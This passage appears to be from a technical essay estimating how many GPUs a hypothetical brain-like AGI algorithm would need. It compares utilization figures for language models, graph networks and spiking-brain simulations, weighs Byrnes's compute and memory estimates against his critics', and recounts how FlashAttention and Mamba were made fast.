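A GPU saves circuitry by giving the same instruction to a group of threads, or parallel strands of a program. Each group has 32 threads on Nvidia's chips. If half the threads need one instruction and half another, the chip runs the two branches in turn, and half the group idles each time. In the worst case, all 32 threads take different branches of equal length, and the group uses about 3% of its capacity. It is hard to tell how much branching would slow a brain-like algorithm. Researchers who simulate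 spiking networks mainly attribute lost speed to memory and communication.

Steps that must run in order are a more certain problem. Schöfmann and colleagues simulate 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and no step can begin before the last one ends. About 25 neurons fire in each step, with 3,880 targets each, so a step takes about 96,000 additions. An H100 at peak speed would finish those in a tenth of a nanosecond, but starting a kernel takes some microseconds, so each step has too little work to keep the chip busy.

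LLM training can use more of a GPU's speed because the whole text is available beforehand, so the chip can process every position in it together. A system that learns by acting can't see its next observation until it has acted. It could still practise in thousands of simulated worlds at once, but it would need to use the same weights in all of them to gain the efficiency of batching.

A larger network has more work to do in each step. The human brain has about a million times as many neurons as that piece of cortex. But a network of that size might not fit in one chip's memory, and then it would have to be split across chips that communicate with each other.

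### Traffic between chips

The roofline model also applies to the links between chips, which are much slower than memory. A GB200 can send 900 billion bytes per second to nearby chips, so it has to do about 2,800 operations for every byte it sends to avoid waiting for the link. Links across a data centre are slower still. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, reports a speed of 400 billion bits (50 billion bytes) per second between GPUs. An H100 on such a link has to do almost 20,000 operations per byte to avoid waiting.

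Larger batches don't always solve this. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of two Google chips that each hold half of a matrix and must add their partial results together. The arithmetic and the traffic between the chips both grow in proportion to the batch, so their ratio depends only on the width of the matrix. On those chips, the matrix has to be more than 8,755 numbers wide for the arithmetic units to stay busy. Language models have matrices of about that width, but an algorithm with many small, loosely connected parts would not.

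LLM developers lose some speed to communication as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the loss at about 10–15% on 64 GPUs, plus 15–25% if successive layers are on different chips, because some chips then wait at the beginning and end of each batch. It also warns that scattering a job at random over a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower. These are rules of thumb for programs that send data in large, predictable blocks.

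Spiking networks send small messages very often. When Schöfmann and colleagues moved their simulation from four chips to eight, its speed fell from 22.7 times real time to 15.6 times. They were using Graphcore's IPUs, which largely remove the memory problem by keeping memory right next to each processor core, but adding chips still slowed the simulation.

### What language models achieve

Developers usually report *model FLOPs utilization*, which counts only the operations the model requires. Chips often do extra work, such as recalculating intermediate results that they had no room to store. *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites a training run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips in which the hardware was 57.8% utilized, but the model's own operations accounted for only 46.2% of the peak. The lower number is the right one for comparing algorithms because recalculation doesn't contribute anything new to the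 result.

The 40% in the earlier examples matches good practice in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 43% for the largest model on 8,192 H100s, and 38% on 16,384 H100s with much longer texts.

Newer figures can be lower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% on Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, or 18% when it includes the slow periods after restarts. As in the Qwen example, the model activates only some of its weights for each token, which makes it harder to give every weight enough inputs. One report can't establish an industry average, but it shows that a competent team may accept about 20% on its main training run.

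The new algorithm compares better if language models use less of a GPU's speed. If language models run at 21% of that speed and the new algorithm at 10%, Byrnes's factor of 1,000 shrinks to about 480 on the same chips, compared with 250 if language models run at 40%.

LLM developers already make this kind of trade between operations and utilization. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares several mixture-of-experts designs. For most of its training, a design with 5.6 billion active weights needed fewer operations to reach the same quality than a rival with 7 to 8.5 billion. Dividing the operations by utilization, which makes them proportional to GPU-hours, changed the result.

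### What brain-like and irregular programs achieve

The most encouraging result comes from SpikingBrain, a pair of Chinese language models with features borrowed from neuroscience. *SpikingBrain* (2025) reports that training the smaller model reached 25.8% utilization on Nvidia's A800 and 23.4% on a Chinese GPU, the MetaX C550, both higher than Beam's figure.

This may be weak evidence about an unfamiliar algorithm. The developers started with an already trained language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and replaced some of its parts. Matrix multiplications still dominate the arithmetic. The spikes can be added after training, with an adjustment that took about an hour and a half on one GPU, so the utilization figures probably describe fairly ordinary training.

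A real neuron fires over time, so a faithful program would go through the time steps one by one. On a GPU, SpikingBrain instead counts how often a neuron would have fired and puts the count into a normal matrix multiplication. A chip built for spikes would expand each count into pulses again and do one addition per pulse. In a compact code that lets later pulses stand for larger numbers, each count takes 1.13 pulses on average, so the GPU's single multiplication is hardly any extra work. This translation works well for speed, but the developers concede that GPUs can't use the silence between spikes to save energy, as a chip built for spikes could.

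Without a translation of this kind, utilization drops sharply. In a comparison that Schöfmann and colleagues compiled, the best GPU result for their piece of cortex came from a single RTX 4090, a gaming card, which ran it 3.7 times faster than real time. That is about 3.5 billion synaptic additions per second, or roughly 0.002% of the card's rated speed of well over 100 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Counting the neuron updates too would raise the figure several times over but leave it far below 1%.

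Larger simulations don't do better. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, on 32 V100s. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time. Each GPU held about two and a half times as many synapses as the RTX 4090 did, yet the simulation was about 55 times slower. Part of the difference is that the V100 is an older chip. Much of the rest is probably due to the exchange of spikes between machines, which Golosio and colleagues describe as the main bottleneck of such simulations.

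In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran a simulation at the scale of the human brain, with 86 billion simple model neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 GPUs. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired seven times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times. About four times as many spikes less than doubled the running time, so much of that time must have gone to something other than delivering spikes. Lu and colleagues conclude that memory access and communication, rather than computation, limit the simulation's speed. The work is also hard to divide evenly among GPUs because some brain regions have far more connections than others. This matters because the slowest GPU determines the total time, as *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), an earlier account of the simulation, notes.

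At seven spikes a second, the GPUs together delivered about 5 trillion synaptic signals per second. If each GPU had a peak of 10 trillion FLOP/s, a modest assumption for a data-centre GPU, that would be 0.004% of their combined peak, counting each signal as one operation. Including the neuron updates could raise this share tenfold or more, but probably not to 1%.

Graph neural networks fall in between, but their published percentages need converting before they can be compared with those for LLMs. *Benchmarking GPU and TPU Performance with Graph Neural Networks* reports a network that reached about 30% of a V100's ordinary 32-bit peak. The V100's matrix units are eight times faster, so the figure is about 4% by the standard applied to LLMs. The same type of network reached only 2.3% on a Google TPU v3, and TPUs make up part of the installed fleet. The networks in *Enabling Accelerators for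 Graph Computing* did worse. On a chip with an ordinary peak of 14 trillion FLOP/s, their matrix operations ran at around 350 billion FLOP/s, and one network managed 74 billion overall.

The results span four orders of magnitude when measured against the 16-bit matrix peak. The two brain simulations count synaptic additions only, and the last row uses the assumed peak:

| Workload | Hardware | Utilization |
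|---|---|---|
| Language model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 8,192 H100s | 43% |
| Language model with brain-inspired parts (*SpikingBrain*) | A800s | 26% |
| Language model (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | B300s | 21% |
| Graph network (*Benchmarking GPU and TPU Performance with Graph Neural Networks*) | V100 | about 4% |
| Matrix operations in graph networks (*Enabling Accelerators for Graph Computing*) | V100 | about 0.3% |
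| Slow graph network (*Enabling Accelerators for Graph Computing*) | V100 | about 0.07% |
| Piece of cortex (Schöfmann and colleagues) | RTX 4090 | about 0.002% |
| Whole human brain (Lu and colleagues) | 14,012 GPUs | about 0.004% |

### Is 10% cautious or generous?

10% of a GPU's speed is a cautious estimate for an algorithm that spends most of its time on large matrix multiplications and uses each weight for at least a few dozen inputs. Models of this kind reach 20% or more even with unusual parts. The original program doesn't have to look like a language model if somebody can translate it into this form.

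If each copy of an algorithm learns its own weights, memory bandwidth limits utilization to 0.3%, unless each copy reuses its weights within a single step. An estimate of 10% is therefore about 30 times too high for such an algorithm. Better code can't raise the limit without changing how the algorithm uses its weights. Training could still be efficient if many streams of experience updated one shared set of weights, and utilization would then drop only when the copies began to learn separately.

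For a program that delivers spikes one at a time, a utilization of 10% is too high by a factor of more than 1,000. This complicates Byrnes's estimate of the computation required, because he derives it from the number of signals that cross synapses. A program that followed that count literally and delivered each signal separately would use only a few thousandths of a percent of a GPU's speed. A utilization of 0.04% already cancels a thousandfold efficiency gain, so even with that gain the program would be slower than a language model on the same chips.

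Byrnes doesn't propose to simulate spikes, however, and neuroscientists use computation on details that an AI developer could leave out, such as time steps of 0.1 milliseconds and a separate delay for each synapse. It is unclear whether the algorithm would stay efficient once translated into dense operations for a GPU. If it needs few operations because it touches only a few scattered weights at a time, making it dense adds back the operations it had saved. Translating SpikingBrain carried almost no penalty, but that model was a dense network to begin with.

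How the algorithm is discovered also narrows the range of plausible utilization. A training run of 2 × 10²² operations on 165 H100s takes two weeks at 10% utilization, but almost five months at 1% and more than a year at 0.3%. At 0.05%, the bandwidth limit for delivering spikes, it takes about eight years. A small group that has already trained a working system in a few weeks must therefore have found a version that runs at several percent or more, or one that needs even fewer operations than Byrnes thinks. In that case, 10% is a reasonable guess for further training but still optimistic for running many copies that learn independently.

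## How much computation and memory one brain-like system would need

The earlier example of one copy per H100 used Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. His critics' figures imply that each copy would need from about 30 to more than a thousand H100s, and most of these critics expect a system to run short of memory before computing power.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates the hardware needed to run a system that can invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. Byrnes gives a 75% probability that one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, could run it at human speed. He assumes that people have been improving the program for about three years since the method became widely known, so the system could need much more hardware in the first weeks after a discovery.

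### Counting the brain's signals

Byrnes starts from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of Carlsmith's methods counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons:

FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

Byrnes reports Carlsmith's inputs as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals per second and 1 to 100 operations per signal. Multiplying the low values gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

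Byrnes thinks most of that range is too high. He traces the estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that treated all neurons like the pyramidal cells of the cortex, which have thousands of synapses each. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses and one operation per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as his bound.

Shavit's slides, *Tissue vs. Silicon*, give an even lower estimate, based on what he calls back-of-the-envelope figures. He multiplies 16 billion cortical neurons by 0.16 signals per second and 700 connections each to get about 2 × 10¹² operations per second, less than his figure for an iPhone. Each neuron has about 7,000 synapses, but he uses 700 connections because one neuron often connects to another at several points. Using 7,000 would give 1.8 × 10¹³, which is within Byrnes's range.

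Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected far more. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. He found only one specific argument for such a high number in the Metaculus discussion, and he suspects that many forecasters were imagining a much larger version of today's LLMs. If so, their median is weak evidence about how much computation a new and more efficient algorithm would need.

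An RTX 4090 is rated at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for ordinary arithmetic, which Byrnes treats as matching his bound of 10¹⁴. But at 10% utilization, even the card's faster matrix units would yield only a little over 10¹³ FLOP/s, so one card is enough only if the true need is well below that bound, as Byrnes believes it is.

### Doing the brain's job without simulating neurons

The number of operations per signal is the least certain input, because real synapses are very complicated. Byrnes compares them to transistors. Modeling everything measurable about a transistor takes dozens of parameters, but an engineer can work out what a digital circuit computes by treating each transistor as a switch. Byrnes cites a model of cortical neurons in which synapses do little more than a few ANDs and ORs. A program could do that with less than one operation per signal.

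Byrnes also distinguishes between simulating a machine and doing the machine's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Programmers who understood how the cortex learns could likewise write its algorithm for a GPU without representing individual neurons. Byrnes guesses that this cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 100, and admits he gives no justification for the number. The requirement would then be 10¹² FLOP/s or less, which is why he calls 10¹⁴ very conservative.

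In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to emulate it perfectly on a PC struggled to reach full speed at 3 gigahertz, whereas less exact emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The two PC speeds differ by a factor of 120, close to Byrnes's guess.

The argument works well against estimates that come from simulating neurons. Lu and colleagues' whole-brain simulation used thousands of GPUs, but that is little evidence of how many GPUs an algorithm that somebody understands would need. The argument is weaker support for any particular low number. A programmer knows that the calculator multiplies, and the laptop's processor has a built-in multiplication instruction. Nobody knows what the cortex computes, so nobody can say whether GPUs have an equally efficient way to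 do it. Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss a principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and will make up for it with brute force.

### How much a brain stores

Byrnes originally put the brain's stored knowledge at no more than about 10 GB. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex mainly holds the kind of knowledge an LLM has, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He also guessed that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would fit into 100 GB after compression and knows about 100 times as much of this material as a person. These guesses imply 1 GB for a tenth of the cortex and 10 GB for all of it. As a rough check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 GB.

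This comes to one bit for every thousand synapses, which looks very wasteful. Byrnes offers two explanations. The visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately in hundreds of thousands of places, whereas a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. This explanation covers only 18% of the neocortex. For the rest, he points out that synapses perform calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations might need 1,000 synapses.

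In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The plain text might compress to 3 GB, but Peek also remembered phone books, which are harder to compress, and nobody knows how much visual detail he kept. Byrnes says the correction hardly changes his conclusions, but it does affect how much hardware is needed. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so a system that really needed 100 GB would take five of them, or two H100s with 80 GB each.

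Progress with language models since then suggests that a brain-like system could be compact. Strong models now run on a single gaming GPU, so a great deal of knowledge and skill can fit into a few tens of gigabytes, although these models' weights stay fixed while they run.

### The case for counting synapses

Byrnes's critics think a working system needs memory in proportion to the number of synapses in the brain, even if those synapses hold little knowledge. The best-known critic, Jacob Cannell, has written at length about the efficiency of brains and chips. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* makes much the same case, accepting the figure of 10¹⁴ signals per second but arguing that a GPU needs more than one operation to process each signal.

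The commenter's first calculation starts from the sparsity of the cortex, where no more than about one in ten possible connections exists within a small region. A GPU that stored the region as a full matrix would therefore need 10¹⁵ entries for 10¹⁴ synapses, and would spend most of its time multiplying zeros. Going through the whole matrix 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's bound. Storing the cerebellum this way would waste an even larger share of the work, because its connections are even sparser.

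The commenter's second calculation is about memory bandwidth. A GPU running a single brain has nothing to batch, so it fetches about one byte from memory for each operation. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, the brain needs 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can move 10¹² bytes per second, so the commenter concludes that one brain would need 100 of these cards.

These two figures are for different programs. Reading the full matrix 100 times a second for one copy would take 10¹⁷ bytes per second, or about 30,000 H100s. To need only 100 gaming cards, a program has to skip the silent synapses and fetch a weight only when a signal arrives. Even then, the cards would have only 2.4 TB of memory in total, while 10¹⁴ weights at one byte each take up 100 TB. Storing them would take about 4,200 cards, so the commenter's estimate is too low unless, as Byrnes believes, the weights can be compressed.

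Other estimates based on synapses are similar. A computer engineer who works on chips for running neural networks assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, at one byte per connection. That comes to 68 TB, and he suggested using 960 A100s, the GPU generation before the H100. Shavit assumes the cortex has 300 trillion synapses at four bytes each, or 1,200 TB. However, his own figures of 16 billion neurons and 7,000 synapses per neuron give only 112 trillion synapses. With 700 connections per neuron, as he assumed when estimating computation, the total would be about 45 TB.

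### Byrnes's replies

Byrnes thinks a program would not need a separate number for each synapse. The cortex groups about 100 neurons into a minicolumn and about 100 minicolumns into a column. He suspects a programmer could write a minicolumn as one unit instead of building it from 100 artificial neurons. Where the brain represents something with a scattered set of active neurons, a program could use a serial number.

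A brain needs a separate copy of a repeated calculation for each place where it applies, such as each patch of the retina. The engineer objected that a GPU does too, but a GPU's main memory can hold one set of weights and use it for every patch. Byrnes also needs to show that most of the cortex is as repetitive as the visual part, which is harder.

Byrnes notes that an RTX 4090 has enough memory bandwidth to read 10 GB of stored knowledge 100 times a second. He doubts that thinking requires even that much reading, because most memories seem to be dormant at any moment. For example, a man may not notice that a painting resembles a drawing from his school days until a friend mentions it. If his brain had compared the painting with everything he knew, he would have noticed at once.

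His two figures fit together only if the program reuses the data it reads. To do 10¹⁴ operations per second with 10¹² bytes per second, the card has to use each byte in 100 operations. An H100 has more bandwidth, so it needs only about 30 operations per byte. If the brain stores a fact a thousand times because a thousand calculations need it, a program could fetch the fact once and do all those calculations together, but only if they happen at the same moment. If the brain uses the fact for one purpose now and another next week, the program saves storage but not bandwidth.

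Cannell's more general objection to small memories, which the commenter spells out, is that a compact representation usually takes more computation to use. Some programs, for example, store a three-dimensional scene as a small neural network and have to run the whole network to find the color of a single point. A larger data structure with an index takes more space but lets the program look up the point in a few steps. On this view, the brain uses more synapses so that it needs fewer operations, and a system that compressed its knowledge into 10 GB would need far more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

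Byrnes tested this against GPT-3. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and similar thinking, it performs 10¹³ operations per second by his upper bound, or 3 × 10¹² in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. He estimated that GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations to process one token and learn from it. GPT-3 therefore uses a tenth as many operations, when it ought to need more. The commenter estimated closer to 8 × 10¹¹ operations for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain, and judged the two about equal.

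The commenter's reading is fairer because the comparison is so loose. A token isn't necessarily equivalent to a thought, and GPT-3 was much less capable than a person. Still, rough parity counts against the claim that compact storage must take an extreme amount of computation to use. The comparison also depends on whether a language model does the same job as the brain's language areas. The commenter thinks it mostly does and cites studies in which language models' activity predicts brain activity. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) also describes brains and deep networks as running the same core process, but it credits Cannell with many of its ideas, so it is hardly independent support. Byrnes replied that two systems can show similar activity patterns and still learn in very different ways.

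By the end of the exchange, the commenter was defending a narrower claim about the brain's design, that its far larger network explains why the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the text that GPT-3 saw. Byrnes called that position coherent, though he thinks it is mostly wrong.

### What learning adds

David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) also bases his estimate on learning. He estimates 1,000 operations per synapse per second, compared with Byrnes's figure of about one. He argues that the slower chemistry inside a neuron can affect what it learns, although neuroscientists often ignore this chemistry because it can't affect a thought that lasts a fraction of a second. He assumes that each small compartment of a neuron has about ten quantities that change about 100 times a second, which gives 1,000 updates a second. For 10¹⁴ synapses, the total is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of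 Carlsmith's range. He adds that his figure would be a lot lower for a system that acted without learning, and that Carlsmith once interviewed him, so the two estimates may not be independent.

Byrnes's comparison with the calculator also applies here, since a program might do with one simple rule what a cell does through chemistry. He also thinks the cortex changes its connections only when something surprises or confuses it, and that fewer than 1% of signals involve learning. If 1% of signals take 1,000 operations each for learning and the rest take one each, the average is about 11 operations per signal. At 10% utilization, a copy would then need 11 H100s to handle 10¹⁴ signals per second.

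Learning may also require more memory than storing what has been learned. In his 2024 corrections, Byrnes distinguishes the useful information a network has stored from its capacity to store more. A learner may need to track a vast number of weak hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one builds up. This would explain why developers often get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. The commenter hold_my_fish had argued earlier that capacity matters more. If so, a 10 GB copy might think well but learn slowly.

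Byrnes reports that Cannell's estimate of about 1,000 GPUs is for training an AGI, not running one, because training needs more memory. A thousand GPUs with 80 GB each can hold 80 TB, which is close to one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. An LLM needs the extra memory only during training, but a system that never stops learning might need it for as long as it runs.

Byrnes accepts that this made a vague worry about memory specific, but he expects researchers to find ways around it. A system could do most of its thinking with a small compressed store and use the large one only when it had something to learn. If 1% of signals used the large store, at one byte each, that store would have to supply 10¹² bytes per second. That is less than a third of one H100's bandwidth, so ordinary server memory, which is cheaper and slower than a GPU's, might be fast enough.

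### Shared weights and separate weights

The number of copies that use the same weights can matter as much as the size of the weights. When an LLM writes for one person, the chip does only about one operation per byte it reads from memory, according to *Von Neumann Refuses to Die*, so cloud companies batch requests from many users. Because every copy in the batch uses the same weights, memory needs to hold them only once.

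Byrnes considers learning on the job essential for real AGI, but copies that learn separately can no longer share one set of weights, so they need more storage and lose the benefit of batching. If a hundred copies of a system with 100 GB of weights start out identical and then diverge, the storage needed for their weights grows from 100 GB to 10 TB.

A copy with its own weights takes up storage even when it is idle. An LLM provider can serve a thousand occasional users from one set of weights, but a thousand systems that learn individually need a thousand sets, which the provider must either keep in memory or load from disk, with a delay, each time someone needs one.

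### Ways to keep most of the sharing

LLM developers already have a partial remedy. They can leave a matrix W of shared weights unchanged and give each copy a small correction, made by multiplying two thin matrices A and B:

weights of one copy = W + A × B

A matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains 67 million weights. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, together they contain 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The chip multiplies the whole batch by W and handles each copy's correction separately.

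This works as long as the private part stays small. With a very large batch, reading the shared weights adds almost no memory traffic per copy, so nearly all the traffic comes from the private weights. If a fraction p of the weights is private, the chip does about 1/p operations for each byte it reads, assuming two-byte weights. An H100 could still reach more than 80% of its peak with 0.4% of the weights private, but less than 4% with 10% private. Reaching 10% of peak requires a private part below about 3%.

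Nobody knows whether a year of learning on the job would fit into 3%. Developers mostly use such corrections to adapt a model to a style or a narrow task, which is a smaller change than learning a new field of science. Byrnes thinks learning involves few of the brain's signals, but this is only weak evidence that a year's learning would fit, because small changes could accumulate to affect most of the weights within months.

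Pooling what the copies learn would let them all keep using the same weights. If a training program updated those weights every night from all the copies' records, each copy would benefit from the experience of all the others, which no group of humans can manage. But a copy that practised a skill in the morning couldn't use it that afternoon unless it could hold the lesson in its working memory. The copies would also tend to share the same blind spots.

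A third arrangement divides the copies into groups, and the copies in each group share one set of weights. If 30 copies share 100 TB of weights, each accounts for about 3.3 TB, or the memory of 42 H100s. If 1,250 copies share them, each accounts for the memory of one H100. Sharing reduces the bandwidth needed per copy less reliably, because copies can use the same fetch of a weight only if they need it at the same time, and a sparse system uses few of its weights at any moment.

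### H100s per copy

The figures of 10¹⁴ in this dispute refer to operations per second, bytes per second and bytes of storage. They lead to very different numbers of chips:

arithmetic: 10¹⁴ FLOP/s / (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10%) = 1 H100

bandwidth: 10¹⁴ bytes/s / (3.35 × 10¹² bytes/s) ≈ 30 H100s

storage: 10¹⁴ bytes / (80 × 10⁹ bytes) = 1,250 H100s

A copy needs the largest of these numbers and not their sum, since every chip supplies all three resources. The same method gives the following results for the other estimates:

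| Assumption about one copy | Requirement | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's bound, at 10% utilization | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1 |
| Byrnes's corrected storage limit | 100 GB | 2 |
| Own weights, three times the size of GPT-3's | 1 TB | 13 |
| One byte read for each signal | 10¹⁴ bytes/s | 30 |
| Full matrices with the zeros included, at 40% utilization | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 250 |
| Davidad's estimate, at 10% utilization | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1,000 |
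| Own weights, one byte per synapse | 100 TB | 1,250 |
| Shavit's storage figure | 1,200 TB | 15,000 |

The row for full matrices uses 40% because its operation count already includes the wasted operations. It applies only if many copies share the weights, since a single copy would reach the bandwidth limit first.

Most of the spread in these estimates comes from storage, although Davidad's reaches 1,000 chips through arithmetic alone. An H100 can read its entire memory about 42 times a second, so a copy that fills its chips' memory runs short of bandwidth only if it needs the average weight more often than that. On these estimates, a synapse carries at most about one signal per second. A system with one weight per synapse would therefore run out of memory long before it ran out of bandwidth, and the figure of 30 chips is realistic only if the system's weights fit into 2.4 TB. The chip count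 depends mainly on how many bytes each copy has to keep for itself, which in turn depends on whether memory has to grow with the number of synapses and whether copies can share it.

At an illustrative price of $3 per H100-hour, a copy costs $3 an hour to run on one chip, $39 on 13 chips and $3,750 on 1,250. The first two prices are low for the work of a brilliant scientist. At $3,750 an hour, a copy would be worth running for most jobs only if it thought much faster than a person or shared its weights with many other copies.

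The size of the discoverer's own cluster limits how much memory the system can need. Byrnes imagines a first training run on about ten H100s, which have a total of 800 GB of memory. Even the 165 chips of the slower version have only 13 TB. A system that worked on such a cluster can't have had a one-byte weight for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, unless it kept most of them in slower memory. If a small group makes the discovery, a copy with its own weights should therefore need between 1 and 165 H100s, and a copy that shares weights with others could need less. This limit wouldn't apply if a lab trained its first system on 100,000 chips.

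## How long it takes to make a new algorithm run fast on existing chips

A researcher with a new learning algorithm usually tests it with a short program in PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks. PyTorch runs operations with prewritten kernels, so large matrix multiplications are fast from the first day. A step with no kernel of its own runs as a chain of small kernels, each of which writes its result to main memory for the next to read. To use thousands of chips well, engineers may have to rearrange the mathematics, write new kernels, choose number formats, split the work across chips and keep the program running when chips fail.

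Rearranging the mathematics and writing kernels usually take the longest. Programmers have done both many times for language models, and two cases are well documented.

### FlashAttention

*Attention* is the step in which a language model compares every token with every other token. N tokens give N² scores, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. The standard program wrote all the scores to main memory, read them back for the softmax, wrote out the weights and read those back. A text of 8,192 tokens has 67 million scores, and a model repeats the step many times in every layer, so the chip spent most of its time moving data.

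Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, removed most of this traffic. Their program handles the scores in blocks small enough for the fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Softmax divides by a total over the whole row, which the program doesn't know until it reaches the last block. It therefore keeps a running total and corrects it whenever a block contains a new largest score:

new total = old total × e^(old maximum − new maximum) + sum of e^(score − new maximum) over the new block

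It corrects the partial output in the same way, so the final result contains no approximation. Attention ran two to four times faster than in earlier optimized programs. The speedup for whole training runs varied. GPT-2 trained three times faster on texts of about 1,000 tokens, but BERT-large, an older language model, trained only 15% faster than the record from an industry speed competition.

Three more versions followed, mostly in response to new chips:

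| Program | Date | Chip | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | H100 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | H100 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | B200 (Blackwell) | up to 71% |

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) doubled the speed on the same A100, partly by cutting operations that the matrix units can't do, each of which takes 16 times as long as one they can. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) made the H100 move data, multiply matrices and calculate softmax at the same time, but it came out well over a year after Nvidia began shipping the chip. The B200's matrix units are so fast that they are no longer the main limit, and *FlashAttention-4* identifies the new bottlenecks as calculating exponentials and moving data in and out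 of the chip's fast memory.

If the first version ran at 25–40% of peak and was two to four times faster than its predecessors, those must have run at around 10%. Researchers introduced the transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, in 2017. So for five years, one of the most heavily used operations in AI ran at about a tenth of the chips' rated speed. Even for a popular method, it can take a long time for somebody to find an available speed-up, although Dao credits the running-total trick itself to earlier papers.

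Recent gains have been much smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) improved on the fourth version of FlashAttention by 7.3% on average. The discoverer of a new algorithm would lose little by running it before engineers had found the last improvements of this size.

### Mamba

FlashAttention gives the same result as the program it replaced. With *state-space models*, researchers changed the algorithm itself to suit the GPU. These models read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary, the state h, instead of comparing all pairs of tokens. At step t, the model updates the state with the input x and calculates an output y:

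h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) describes how the design developed. In S4, an early version from 2022, A and B were the same at every step, so a program could work out in advance how each input would affect every later output, and process the whole text in parallel during training. Mamba, which Gu and Dao released at the end of 2023, let A and B depend on the input, so the model could choose what to remember. This worked much better on language, but the old parallel method no longer applied. Gu and Dao wrote a kernel for the new calculation, but it didn't use the matrix units.

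Five months later, Mamba-2 replaced the table of numbers A_t with a single number a_t. Substituting each state into the next then gives:

y_t = sum over j ≤ t of (C_t · B_j) × (a_{j+1} × ... × a_t) × x_j

Each output is now a weighted sum of the inputs so far, much as in attention, and the weights form a matrix. The program cuts the text into blocks, uses matrix multiplication within each block, and passes the state from one block to the next. The new core calculation ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's optimized kernel and could use a state eight times as large.

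Dao and Gu admit that the change slightly reduced what the model could express. In their tests, a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion weights still did better than a Mamba model of about the same size. But a different algorithm could have failed if it depended on the part its developers simplified.

The brain-like case probably resembles Mamba more than FlashAttention, because a learner that updates itself after every experience also has steps that depend on earlier ones. It took about two years to get from S4 to a version of Mamba that used the matrix units, and much of that time went into finding a model worth speeding up. Once Mamba existed, making it fast took months. Dao and Gu could do this because Mamba's recurrence is linear. Each step only multiplies the state and adds to it, so they could write many steps as one formula. A neuron that fires when its voltage crosses a threshold is not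 linear, so its steps can't be combined this way, and writing better kernels wouldn't change that.

### Methods that stayed slow

Before FlashAttention, many researchers tried to speed up attention by approximating it, for example by skipping most pairs of tokens. These methods needed far fewer operations, but Dao and colleagues observed that they often saved no time, because their designers had counted operations and ignored memory traffic. A year later, Dao wrote that, as far as he knew, most large training runs still used standard attention.

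Some approximations eventually became fast. Linear attention, a family that dates from 2020, is closely related to Mamba-2, and a descendant called GatedDeltaNet now runs inside one of Alibaba's Qwen language models. Direct simulation of spiking neurons is a clearer failure, because after years of tuning for GPUs it still uses only a tiny fraction of a chip's rated speed.

Approximate attention also had to compete with a method that worked well and kept getting faster. An algorithm that was a thousand times more efficient would have no such rival, so engineers would spend longer trying to make it run fast.

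### Number formats, many chips and failures

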